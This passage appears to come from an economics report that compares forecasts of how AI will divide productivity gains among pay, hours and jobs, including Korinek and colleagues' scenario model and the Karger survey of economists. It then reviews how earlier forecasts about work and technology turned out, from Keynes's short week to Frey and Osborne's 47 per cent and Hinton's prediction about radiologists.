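Acemoglu assumed that AI could do about 20 per cent of work tasks, and that using it would be cost-effective for 23 per cent of those within ten years. He estimated that it would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27 per cent, and that labour makes up 53.5 per cent of all costs. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

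Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to several of them produce a very different total. If AI can do half of all tasks, firms use it for 60 per cent of those, and it saves 40 per cent of the labour cost, the gain is 6.4 per cent, or about 0.6 points a year, which is within Aghion and Bunel's range. These inputs are invented, but each is less than three times Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel count tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, and they assume that firms will find more of them worth automating. Acemoglu thinks that most of these tasks are worth little or are still too hard for AI to do reliably.

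Acemoglu's total now looks too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of tasks, and that people used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time. With their estimates of the saving per task, the formula gives a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent so far, at least a third of what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. The one-in-ten figure is partly a judgement, since surveys record which firms use AI but not how often.

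The formula does not determine how the gain is divided. It counts a saving the same whether a machine takes over the task or a person does it faster, and it has no term for who gets the money.

### A model that divides the gain

Korinek and colleagues start from this formula and add what it leaves out. Their paper, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, projects the American economy to the start of 2030.

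The model treats the economy as a list of tasks. AI can affect some of them, people and firms use it for some of those, and each use brings a productivity gain. The automation share is how often AI does the task alone instead of helping a person. New tasks for people replace some of the automated ones. AI can affect only "cognitive" jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up about 62 per cent of employment.

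Automated tasks need computers and data centres, so firms want more capital. Its owners supply more only if it pays better, and the stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it. Firms also need fewer cognitive workers. These workers' wages fall slowly, each year closing half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. Until wages reach that level, firms lay people off, and those people have to look for other kinds of work, which takes time.

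Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, per cent of all tasks | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of those done with AI, per cent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain on each, per cent | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Automation share, per cent | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
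| GDP, per cent above the no-AI path | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Average wage, per cent above the no-AI path | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Employment, per cent relative to the no-AI path | −0.1 | −0.8 | −8.4 |
| Labour income, per cent above the no-AI path | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour share, per cent | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Labour's part of the extra income, per cent | 22 | 10 | 1 |

The employment row follows from the paper's unemployment rates, and the last row is calculated as follows. Without AI, workers get $60 of every $100 of output. In the modest scenario, output is $101.60 and labour income is 0.6 per cent higher, at $60.36. Workers therefore get 36 cents of the extra $1.60, a little over a fifth. In the substantial scenario they get 84 cents of the extra $8.30, about a tenth, and in the extreme scenario they get 30 cents of the extra $32.40, about a hundredth.

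Part of the owners' gain goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Deducting depreciation at the paper's rates raises labour's share of the extra income to about 30, 14 and 1 per cent, which does not change the overall result much.

In the extreme scenario, labour income barely changes because higher pay offsets lower employment. People with jobs earn 9.7 per cent more on average, but 8.4 per cent fewer people have jobs. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 33.6 per cent more because their labour has become relatively scarce.

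### Which assumptions drive the result

Automation, partly offset by new tasks, is the main reason the labour share falls. In the substantial scenario, people and firms use AI for 12 per cent of all tasks, and AI does three quarters of those alone, so workers lose 9 per cent of their tasks. New tasks replace a quarter of those, leaving a net loss of 6.75 per cent. Automated tasks also get cheaper, so a larger part of spending goes to the tasks people still do, which raises the labour share by about 2 per cent. Capital gets more expensive, which lowers it by about 1.5 per cent. Together, these effects reduce the labour share by roughly 6.2 per cent, from 60 per cent to about 56.3 per cent. The full model gives 56.1 per cent.

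The modest scenario assumes one new task for workers for every two automated, based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's rough estimate for 1987–2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks for workers. That has no precedent in their data, but AI that does most cognitive work could well take the new tasks too.

The supply of capital determines how much of the gain reaches wages, and nobody has measured it for AI. Korinek and colleagues reran two scenarios with different values for this supply, showing how labour's share of the extra income would change.

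| Extra capital for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 6 per cent | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage, per cent above the no-AI path | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Substantial: labour's part of the extra income, per cent | Below zero | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| Extreme: average wage, per cent above the no-AI path | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| Extreme: labour's part of the extra income, per cent | Below zero | 1 | 12 | 24 |

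When capital is scarce, workers as a group end up poorer than they would be without AI, even though the economy is larger. Allen also attributes Britain's slow wage growth before 1840 to scarce capital. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 per cent as a compromise, because historical saving rates suggest a lower number but companies can raise money for data centres around the world and build them in a year or two. Even with unlimited capital, workers get only about a quarter of the extra income, because the additional machines also have to earn their normal return.

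The speed at which wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would be 42 per cent below the no-AI path and overall unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent. If wages closed just a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive pay would be 2.8 per cent above that path, but unemployment would reach 15.2 per cent. There is no agreed estimate of how fast wages adjust. Payroll records of young Americans show less hiring and little change in relative pay, which fits slow adjustment better.

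The model's assumptions also rule out some outcomes. The labour force grows by 0.33 per cent a year whatever AI does, and each member either has a job or is looking for one. Nobody can work a shorter week in any scenario, whatever the effect of AI. This matters most in the extreme case. If everyone who would have had a job without AI kept one, and they shared the remaining work equally, today's 34.4-hour private-sector week would shrink to about 31.5 hours. That figure only indicates the scale, because displaced accountants can't easily take over hours from electricians, who would be in demand.

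Korinek and colleagues also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of it, but not enough to keep the same number of people working on it. This assumption rules out the early growth phase that Bessen found in cotton, steel and cars, when falling prices created jobs. Some of the economists who reviewed the paper questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model. Others thought that the modest scenario understates what is already visible, or that the extreme one is better treated as a thought experiment.

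The model's baseline is also optimistic for workers. It assumes that without AI, pay would grow as fast as productivity and the labour share would stay at 60 per cent, but the actual labour share has fallen for 25 years. If it keeps falling for reasons other than AI, workers will do worse than in any of the scenarios.

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can be ruled out yet. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI. The typical respondent thought that by 2030 AI would handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, that people would use it for 40 per cent of what it can do, and that it would cut the time such a task takes by about a third.

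When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through the model, the median result was 8.6 per cent more GDP and a labour share of 57.2 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. (The GDP gain is 10 per cent in Anthropic's interactive version.) This isn't really a public forecast of the division, because respondents weren't asked about new tasks or the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues took those values from the substantial scenario.

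### What economists expect

The best source for probabilities is the survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Answering took an average of eight hours. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted finished, so the sample may be unusual, although weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the results.

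The respondents gave an overall forecast and then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, compared with 47 per cent for moderate progress and 39 per cent for slow progress. They answered before most of this year's advances in AI and might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance.

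The table shows the median economist's answers. The growth rates are averages for the five years before each date.

| | Starting value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, per cent a year | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Productivity growth, per cent a year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Labour force participation, per cent | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
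| Labour share, per cent | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. AI would account for only part of a sharp fall to 55 per cent by 2050. Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 per cent even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference is equivalent to about 10 million people. Some might be retiring early on comfortable savings, and others might have given up looking for work. The survey does not distinguish between these groups, so part of the fall could be people taking productivity gains as free time.

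The rapid scenario implies a very uneven division. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, calculates that under rapid progress the economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, but the typical household's income would be only 7 per cent higher. If the labour share applied to the whole economy, total labour income would be about 12 per cent higher, and workers would get about a quarter of the extra output. That is close to their share in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, and far above the one-hundredth they get in the extreme scenario.

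AI experts are more worried than economists about how the gains will be divided. In the rapid scenario, they expect GDP to grow by 5.3 per cent a year before 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5 per cent, but they expect a smaller benefit for the typical family than the economists do. They forecast a labour share of 40 per cent and a median household income of $95,000.

The medians are not quite consistent with each other. Output growth of 2.5 per cent and productivity growth of 2.0 per cent would require total hours to grow by 0.5 per cent a year until 2030. But a fall in participation from 62.6 to 61.0 per cent would by itself shrink the labour force by about 0.5 per cent a year, and the adult population is growing by only about 0.4 per cent. Headcount would then be flat or falling, so hours per worker would have to rise by more than half a per cent a year. Respondents probably did not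 mean to predict this, since each median comes from a separate question. The survey did not ask about working hours, and such a question might have exposed the inconsistency.

Karger and colleagues also found that, among economists and AI experts, which AI scenario occurs explains less than 5 per cent of the total variation in forecasts of GDP growth and participation for 2050. Most of the variation comes from doubt about what very capable AI would do to output and jobs. In the economists' rapid scenario, the typical range for participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 per cent.

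### Official projections and prediction platforms

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts that Congress uses for the federal budget. CBO (2026) projects that the economy's capacity to produce will grow by 2.1 per cent a year in 2026–30 and 1.8 per cent a year in 2031–36. AI contributes little to this growth: Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects it to make output 1 per cent larger by 2036 than it would otherwise be. The think tank AEI puts the assumed boost to productivity growth at 0.1 percentage points a year, which adds up to roughly the same amount over ten years. CBO's headcount forecast depends mostly on other causes. It expects labour force participation to fall slightly from 62.5 per cent in 2025, and lower immigration to slow the growth of the labour force.

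Other official and academic estimates of the total gain range widely. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD study that estimates AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates a total gain of 1.5 per cent of GDP by 2035. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats the division as a separate uncertainty. Its scenarios combine faster productivity growth with different amounts of job displacement and different capital shares to estimate how each would affect federal debt.

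Metaculus, a website where volunteers and paid forecasters predict events, publishes the only forecast with a number for hours across all workers. The median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that US employment will be 1 per cent higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5 per cent lower in 2030 and 4 per cent lower in 2035. The forecasters also expect the average working week to be about two hours shorter by 2035 and median pay to be higher. They update their answers continuously, so these numbers will change.

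In the first round, Metaculus forecast a 34-hour week in 2035, down from 38, and 3 per cent fewer jobs. Within months, the expected cut in hours halved and the expected job losses grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected about 3 per cent more jobs over a similar period.

A typical question on the hub has only 27 forecasters, according to Metaculus, and only 29 had answered its question about the percent change in the real hourly median wage. In their comments, some expect people who lose their jobs to AI to compete for the remaining ones and push wages down, while others note that median pay can rise simply because the mix of workers changes. Forecasters also warn that people may take the time AI saves as "dark leisure", staying at work while doing less, as the Korean survey found.

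### What company leaders predict

Business leaders have made the most dramatic predictions, and they contradict each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. One outcome he described combined 20 per cent unemployment with 10 per cent annual economic growth. That is close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where unemployment is 11.9 per cent and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. Amodei's prediction is therefore coherent, but it requires growth that no rich country has come near. In the economists' rapid scenario, median unemployment in 2030 is 6 per cent.

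Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, also expects AI to eliminate jobs, but he has guessed that people in rich countries will work three and a half days a week in 20 to 40 years. Bill Gates has suggested a week of two or three days, and Elon Musk has predicted that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years.

Ordinary productivity growth would be enough to allow the three-and-a-half-day week that Dimon guesses at. Moving from five days would cut hours by 30 per cent. If that took 30 years and productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, people would have to take about 60 per cent of the gain as time off. In the three American booms they took a fifth or less. Workers, employers or governments would therefore have to make a very different choice from the one they have made since the Second World War.

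Musk's prediction depends mainly on how income is divided, because work is optional only for people who have another source of income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, just keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the US now spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. None of the executives has set out how such an income would reach people, so their statements are better read as hopes or warnings than as forecasts. AI company leaders also benefit when investors and customers believe that their products can replace a lot of labour.

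### The forecasts side by side

A dash in the table means the forecast has no figure for that outcome. The figures for Korinek and colleagues and CBO's output figure are differences from a path without AI. The others are totals, which include the effects of ageing, immigration and everything else that affects the economy. The figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel are gains in total factor productivity, which are usually somewhat smaller than the gains in output.

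| Forecast | Output | Hours per worker | Headcount | Pay | Labour share | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.7% | — | — | — | Falls, no figure | 10 years | — |
| Aghion and Bunel | +5 to 13% | — | — | — | — | 10 years | — |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | +1.6% | Fixed | −0.1% | +0.7% | 59.4% | 2030 | — |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | +8.3% | Fixed | −0.8% | +2.1% | 56.1% | 2030 | — |
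| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | +32.4% | Fixed | −8.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 2030 | — |
| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | 2.5% a year | — | Participation 61.0% | Household income $83,967 | 54.3% | 2030 | Median forecast |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI | 3.5% a year | — | Participation 55.0% | Household income $100,000 | 45.0% | 2050 | 14% |
| CBO | +1% from AI | — | Participation falls slightly | — | — | 2036 | — |
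| Metaculus | — | About 2 hours a week less | −4% | Median rises | Open question | 2035 | Median forecast |
| Amodei | 10% a year in one version | — | Unemployment 10–20% | — | — | By 2030 | — |
| Dimon | — | 3.5-day week | AI eliminates jobs, no figure | — | — | 20 to 40 years | — |

Hours have the fewest forecasts. Only Metaculus and the executives forecast a number, and the one full model holds hours fixed. When forecasters leave out changes in hours, any labour that AI saves has to show up as extra output or fewer workers. The forecasts may therefore overstate job losses, though probably not by much over a few years, because hours have fallen slowly in the past.

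The probability column is nearly as empty. A median forecast is the middle of a range of views, and the 14 per cent figure is the chance that AI reaches certain abilities. Neither gives the probability of a particular division between pay, hours and jobs.

### How the forecasts compare with past booms

In the three American booms, **hours per worker** fell by 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year. Metaculus' current forecast of a two-hour cut by 2035 implies a fall of about 0.5 per cent a year, at the top of that range. The four-hour cut forecast in the first round would have required 1.1 per cent a year, close to the exceptional pace of 1913–29. Dimon's three-and-a-half-day week would require 0.9 to 1.8 per cent a year for two to four decades. Halving the week, as Gates suggests, would take about 175 years at the long-run pace that Boppart and Krusell describe. The current Metaculus forecast is plausible,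 but the executives' predictions would require a break from the historical pattern.

Headcount rose in all four booms. Between mid-2026 and 2030 it also rises by roughly 1.1 per cent in the modest scenario and 0.4 per cent in the substantial one, because the labour force keeps growing. In the extreme scenario it falls by about 7 per cent, slightly more than payrolls fell in the recession of 2007–09. Firms expect a 0.7 per cent cut over three years, which is close to the substantial scenario.

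The 4 per cent fall in jobs that Metaculus forecasts by 2035 would also break with the historical record. It would leave over 11 million fewer jobs than the Bureau projects. But the labour force grew much faster in those booms than it is growing now, so even a modest AI effect could turn a small increase in jobs into a fall.

Pay grew at least three quarters as fast as productivity in two of the four booms. Comparing the scenarios with those booms requires adding back the 1.67 per cent a year by which pay and productivity would grow without AI. Pay then rises nearly nine tenths as fast as output per worker in the modest scenario, about half as fast in the substantial one and about a third as fast in the extreme one. The modest scenario resembles the 1920s or the post-war boom. The substantial one is a little worse for workers than Crafts's estimate for industrial Britain, and the extreme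 one is closer to Allen's.

In their overall forecast, the economists expect median household income to grow by 0.6 per cent a year to 2030, less than a third as fast as productivity. Household income differs from hourly pay, and falling labour-force participation lowers it. Even so, the median economist seems to expect the typical family to gain less from each point of productivity growth than the American record suggests, with or without rapid AI.

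The labour share fell by more than three points in at most one of the four booms. In the substantial scenario it falls by 3.9 points in under four years, which would be very fast. In the extreme scenario it falls by nearly 15 points, which has no peacetime precedent in the American data.

However, the booms are a poor guide to the economists' longer forecasts, because most of the decline in the American labour share happened outside them. The Bureau's measure has dropped by about 11 points since early 2000. Even in their rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, the economists expect the labour share to fall by 10.5 points by 2050, about as much as it fell over the last 25 years.

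The economists surveyed may have forecast too small a fall in labour's share of income by 2030. They expected it to fall 1.2 points in five years, and by the Bureau's measure it fell by about that much in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The survey's starting value is higher than the Bureau's recent figures, so the levels may not match exactly, and part of that year's fall came from a burst of inflation that could reverse. But if the share stays where it is, the median forecast will have been too optimistic even with no further effect from AI.

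## How earlier forecasts about work and technology turned out

Economists, engineers and governments have been forecasting what machines will do to work for about a century, and many of the dates they named have passed. For such a forecast to come true, the technology has to arrive, firms have to adopt it, customers have to respond to lower prices as expected, and the gain has to go where the forecaster thought it would. Knowing where each forecast failed is useful because misjudging the technology requires a different correction from misjudging what people would do with the money.

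### Keynes and the short week

In a 1930 essay, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in 100 years. He thought that three hours' work a day would then satisfy most people's wish for something to do. Economists still argue about the essay.

Crafts (2021) checked both predictions against British data in *The 15-Hour Week*. Real income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, already within the range Keynes predicted for 2030. Hours fell much less than he predicted. British men worked 48 hours a week in 1931, averaged over the year, and about 35 in 2011.

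Measured by growth rates, British men took roughly a sixth of the productivity gain as shorter hours. Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week, with incomes four to eight times higher, would have required them to take about two fifths. He was right about growth but overestimated how much of it people would take as shorter hours. The reasons may include status-seeking and more enjoyable work, two of six explanations in a Bureau of Labor Statistics review.

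Keynes's forecast looks more accurate when time outside paid work is counted over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man could expect 169,000 waking hours outside paid work in 1931 and 268,000 in 2011, a rise of 58 per cent. That is probably more than Keynes would have predicted, given how long people in 1930 expected to live. More than two thirds of the increase came in retirement.

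But that comparison makes Keynes's forecast look more accurate than it was. About three quarters of the extra retirement came from people living longer rather than choosing to spend productivity gains on free time. Men also did more housework as their wives took paid jobs, and leisure alone rose by only 37 to 48 per cent. Still, figures for the working week leave out the time off that people take at the end of their careers.

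*The American Challenge* (1967), by the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, drew on the work of the futurist Herman Kahn to predict that within 30 years Americans would work four seven-hour days a week for 39 weeks a year. That is about 1,100 hours a year, but the average American worker still worked about 1,800 in 2000. Productivity rose by roughly 80 per cent between 1967 and 2000, so a cut to 1,100 hours would have used up nearly the whole gain and left workers with about the same yearly incomes as in 1967, which few people would have chosen.

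### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers and self-regulating machines would together produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income because they expected that jobs would no longer provide enough of it.

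"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, warned that machines would cause unemployment but gave no date. American employers added about 12 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. The memorandum had overestimated what the machines of the time could do and how quickly firms would buy them. Demand also grew, helped by a large tax cut that Johnson had signed a month before the memorandum and later by spending on the Vietnam War and social programmes. The memorandum may therefore have been right that unemployment was a danger but wrong that machines were the reason.

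*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) compares the 2010s stories about robots taking jobs with the automation scare of the 1960s, which led President Johnson to set up a national commission on technology and automation. In its 1966 report, the commission concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs, while the general level of demand determines how many people are out of work. It expected no sharp break in productivity growth over the next decade.

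That was a much better forecast. Productivity growth did not jump, and from 1973 it slowed. Unemployment reached 9 per cent in 1975 because of an oil shock and a recession. The commission still treated job losses as harmful, and it too recommended a minimum income, along with public jobs for people who could not find work.

*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* cites a 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that AI would soon replace all human labour. That prediction was decades too early, but Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, credit Simon with foreseeing, in an essay from the same year, that computers would take over routine, rule-based jobs.

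### Offshoring

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder concluded that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs could potentially move abroad within a decade or two, because the internet could allow office work to be done in India or China. He ranked 817 occupations by whether the work had to happen at a particular American location or face to face. Data entry and computer programming scored 100, the most offshorable score, while farmers and judges scored 25 or less.

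Blinder said this was not an estimate of how many jobs would actually move, and he expected that number to be much smaller. Forrester Research, a consultancy, forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would move by 2015.

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores for how easily jobs could move offshore with Census Bureau data for 414 occupations. Over the decade, jobs with high scores had grown no faster or slower than jobs with low ones, but the share of people working at home had risen most in the highest-scoring occupations. Blinder was right that the technology would separate the work from the office, but firms mostly used it to let Americans work from home.

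Adam Ozimek did this study for Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, which benefits when people think well of remote work. But the job counts support the conclusion. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations added jobs and 11 cut them. Together, the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. This net figure covers only some occupations, so it doesn't show how many jobs went abroad, but it makes Forrester's 3.4 million look far too high.

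### The 47 per cent

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, which is the most quoted number in this field. They began with a workshop where machine-learning experts judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, and the experts said yes for 37. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these answers, using nine job characteristics such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, and applied it to 702 occupations. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was at least 70 per cent.

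Osborne and Frey have since complained that readers mistook this for a forecast of job losses. They point to the original paper, in which they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" and did not specify a number of years. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, nevertheless summarised the result as 47 per cent of jobs being destroyed, and replied that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013.

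Readers had some reason to take the estimates as a forecast. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) quotes one passage in which Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and another that suggested a timescale of a decade or two.

Coelli and Borland also tested whether the scores predicted employment growth. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others. But once they allowed for whether a job consisted of routine work, as economists had been doing since 2003, the link between the scores and job growth weakened by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Five years is too short to settle whether a forecast for a decade or two was right.

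The method has weaknesses unrelated to the test period. Raising the threshold for "high risk" from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the share of jobs in that category from 64 to 31 per cent. The experts also labelled accountants fully automatable, although accountants interview staff, interpret results and design the automated systems. The model put personal care aides at high risk, but their number nearly doubled in five years, to over 2 million.

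Osborne and Frey cited waiters as a success for their model. Their experts had thought the job was safe from automation, but the model rated it as at risk, and Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, then opened. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019. Its opening showed that the technology existed, but whether it spread still depended on customers and costs.

Frey and Osborne's ranking also rated some jobs as safer than they now appear. It treated creative and social intelligence as the main barriers to automation, and gave application software developers only about a 4 per cent chance of being automated. Generative AI weakened those barriers, and programming is now among the jobs most exposed to it. According to Fortune (2023), Frey and Osborne revisited their paper after generative AI arrived to ask whether they had underestimated its near-term effects.

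### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later earned a Nobel prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. An ageing population needs more scans, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites data showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years before. It also cites an official projection of 5 per cent growth in those jobs in 2024–34, against 3 per cent for all occupations.

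Hinton has since accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said he had looked too narrowly at image analysis and expected change too quickly, but that the direction was right, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the technical prediction from the advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on whether software could read a scan, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on regulation, radiologists' other work and how many scans doctors order.

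Bad advice of this kind does harm. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If enough students did so, the forecast itself would have made radiologists scarcer and better paid.

### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published ten-year projections of employment by occupation for decades, and it checks their accuracy. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that over 50 years they had captured the broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate as methods changed.

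In the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, published in April 2026, the projections got the direction of change right 86 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent in the evaluation for 2012–22. Most occupations grow, which makes the direction easier to predict. In 2014–24, 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right 82 per cent of the time.

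The Bureau also compares its projections with a naive model, which assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. For detailed occupations, the Bureau's total error was only 7 per cent smaller than the model's. Its projections were closer in 475 occupations and further off in 345. The Bureau made a larger mistake about total growth, projecting that employment would grow by 6.5 per cent when it grew by 12.9 per cent. It attributes this to the strength of the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic.

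Michael Handel, in a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, looked specifically at 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples of jobs in danger. Between 2008 and 2018 they grew by 7.5 per cent, almost exactly the 7.8 per cent the Bureau had projected. The total hides large errors in both directions:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18, per cent | Actual change, per cent |
|---|---|---|
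| Telemarketers | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Journalists | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Ticket agents | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7 | +32.0 |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 | +49.4 |

Some of the fall in the number of programmers probably came from employers calling the same people software developers. Even so, the Bureau badly underestimated how fast individual occupations could shrink. Frey and Osborne had complained that its projections lag behind technology, and for these jobs their criticism was fair.

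Steep falls in an occupation's employment are rare. For 47 per cent of jobs to disappear in 20 years, employment would have to shrink by about 27 per cent a decade. Handel found that only 15 per cent of occupations, which held 9 per cent of all jobs, shrank by 25 per cent or more a decade between 1999 and 2018.

Forecasters have also misjudged which jobs would grow. Bishop and Carter write in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?* that some analysts in the early 1980s used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to predict a shift towards low-skilled work. Instead, managerial and professional jobs grew fastest.

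### Pay

Forecasts of pay are harder to judge because economists seldom made them explicitly. Most growth models assumed that labour's share of income stayed constant, so in those models pay rose with productivity.

When Congress linked Social Security pensions to inflation in 1972, the programme's actuaries assumed that wages would rise by 5 per cent a year and prices by 2.75 per cent. Prices rose faster than wages in several years of the next decade, and Congress had to repair the programme's finances in 1977 and 1983.

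Someone who extended the post-war trend in 1973 would have expected real hourly pay to grow by 2.6 per cent a year, or about 75 per cent in total by 1995. It grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Annual productivity growth slowed from 2.8 to about 1.5 per cent, which accounts for most of the error in average pay. Stansbury and Summers found that, over the longer run, rising inequality added an error of similar size for typical workers.

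This time the technology did what optimists had hoped, and the computer boom briefly revived the old link between productivity and wages. Some economists expected the labour share to recover after 2001, but it did not. In a review of the research, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now warns that productivity growth has historically raised wages but may not do so in future, because owners or a few groups of workers could take the gains.

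### The opposite error

The forecasts of job losses were all too pessimistic, but recent forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

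Forecasters made smaller errors about the use of AI. Most expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

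Todd's evidence therefore doesn't show that labour-market forecasts are too cautious. It doesn't show that they are sound either, because a forecast of little change over 18 months is nearly always right. American employers pay their staff more than $15 trillion a year, so even if every dollar of that $100 billion in revenue had replaced a dollar of American pay, the loss would be under 1 per cent of the total. Firms normally expect to save more than they spend on AI, so the loss could be larger, but it would still be hard to see in national totals.

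The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance. If the right figure was 50 per cent, a rough estimate that treats their median answers as averages lowers the forecast labour share for 2030 from 54.3 to about 53.3 per cent, and labour force participation from 61.0 to about 60.2 per cent. These changes are small because the economists expect even very capable AI to change the labour market slowly. If they are wrong about that, their labour market forecasts will be wrong even if they predict AI's abilities correctly.

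Todd also offers a rule for company leaders, the only group that was slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. That rule comes from predictions about AI, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the same people's predictions about unemployment.

### The scores

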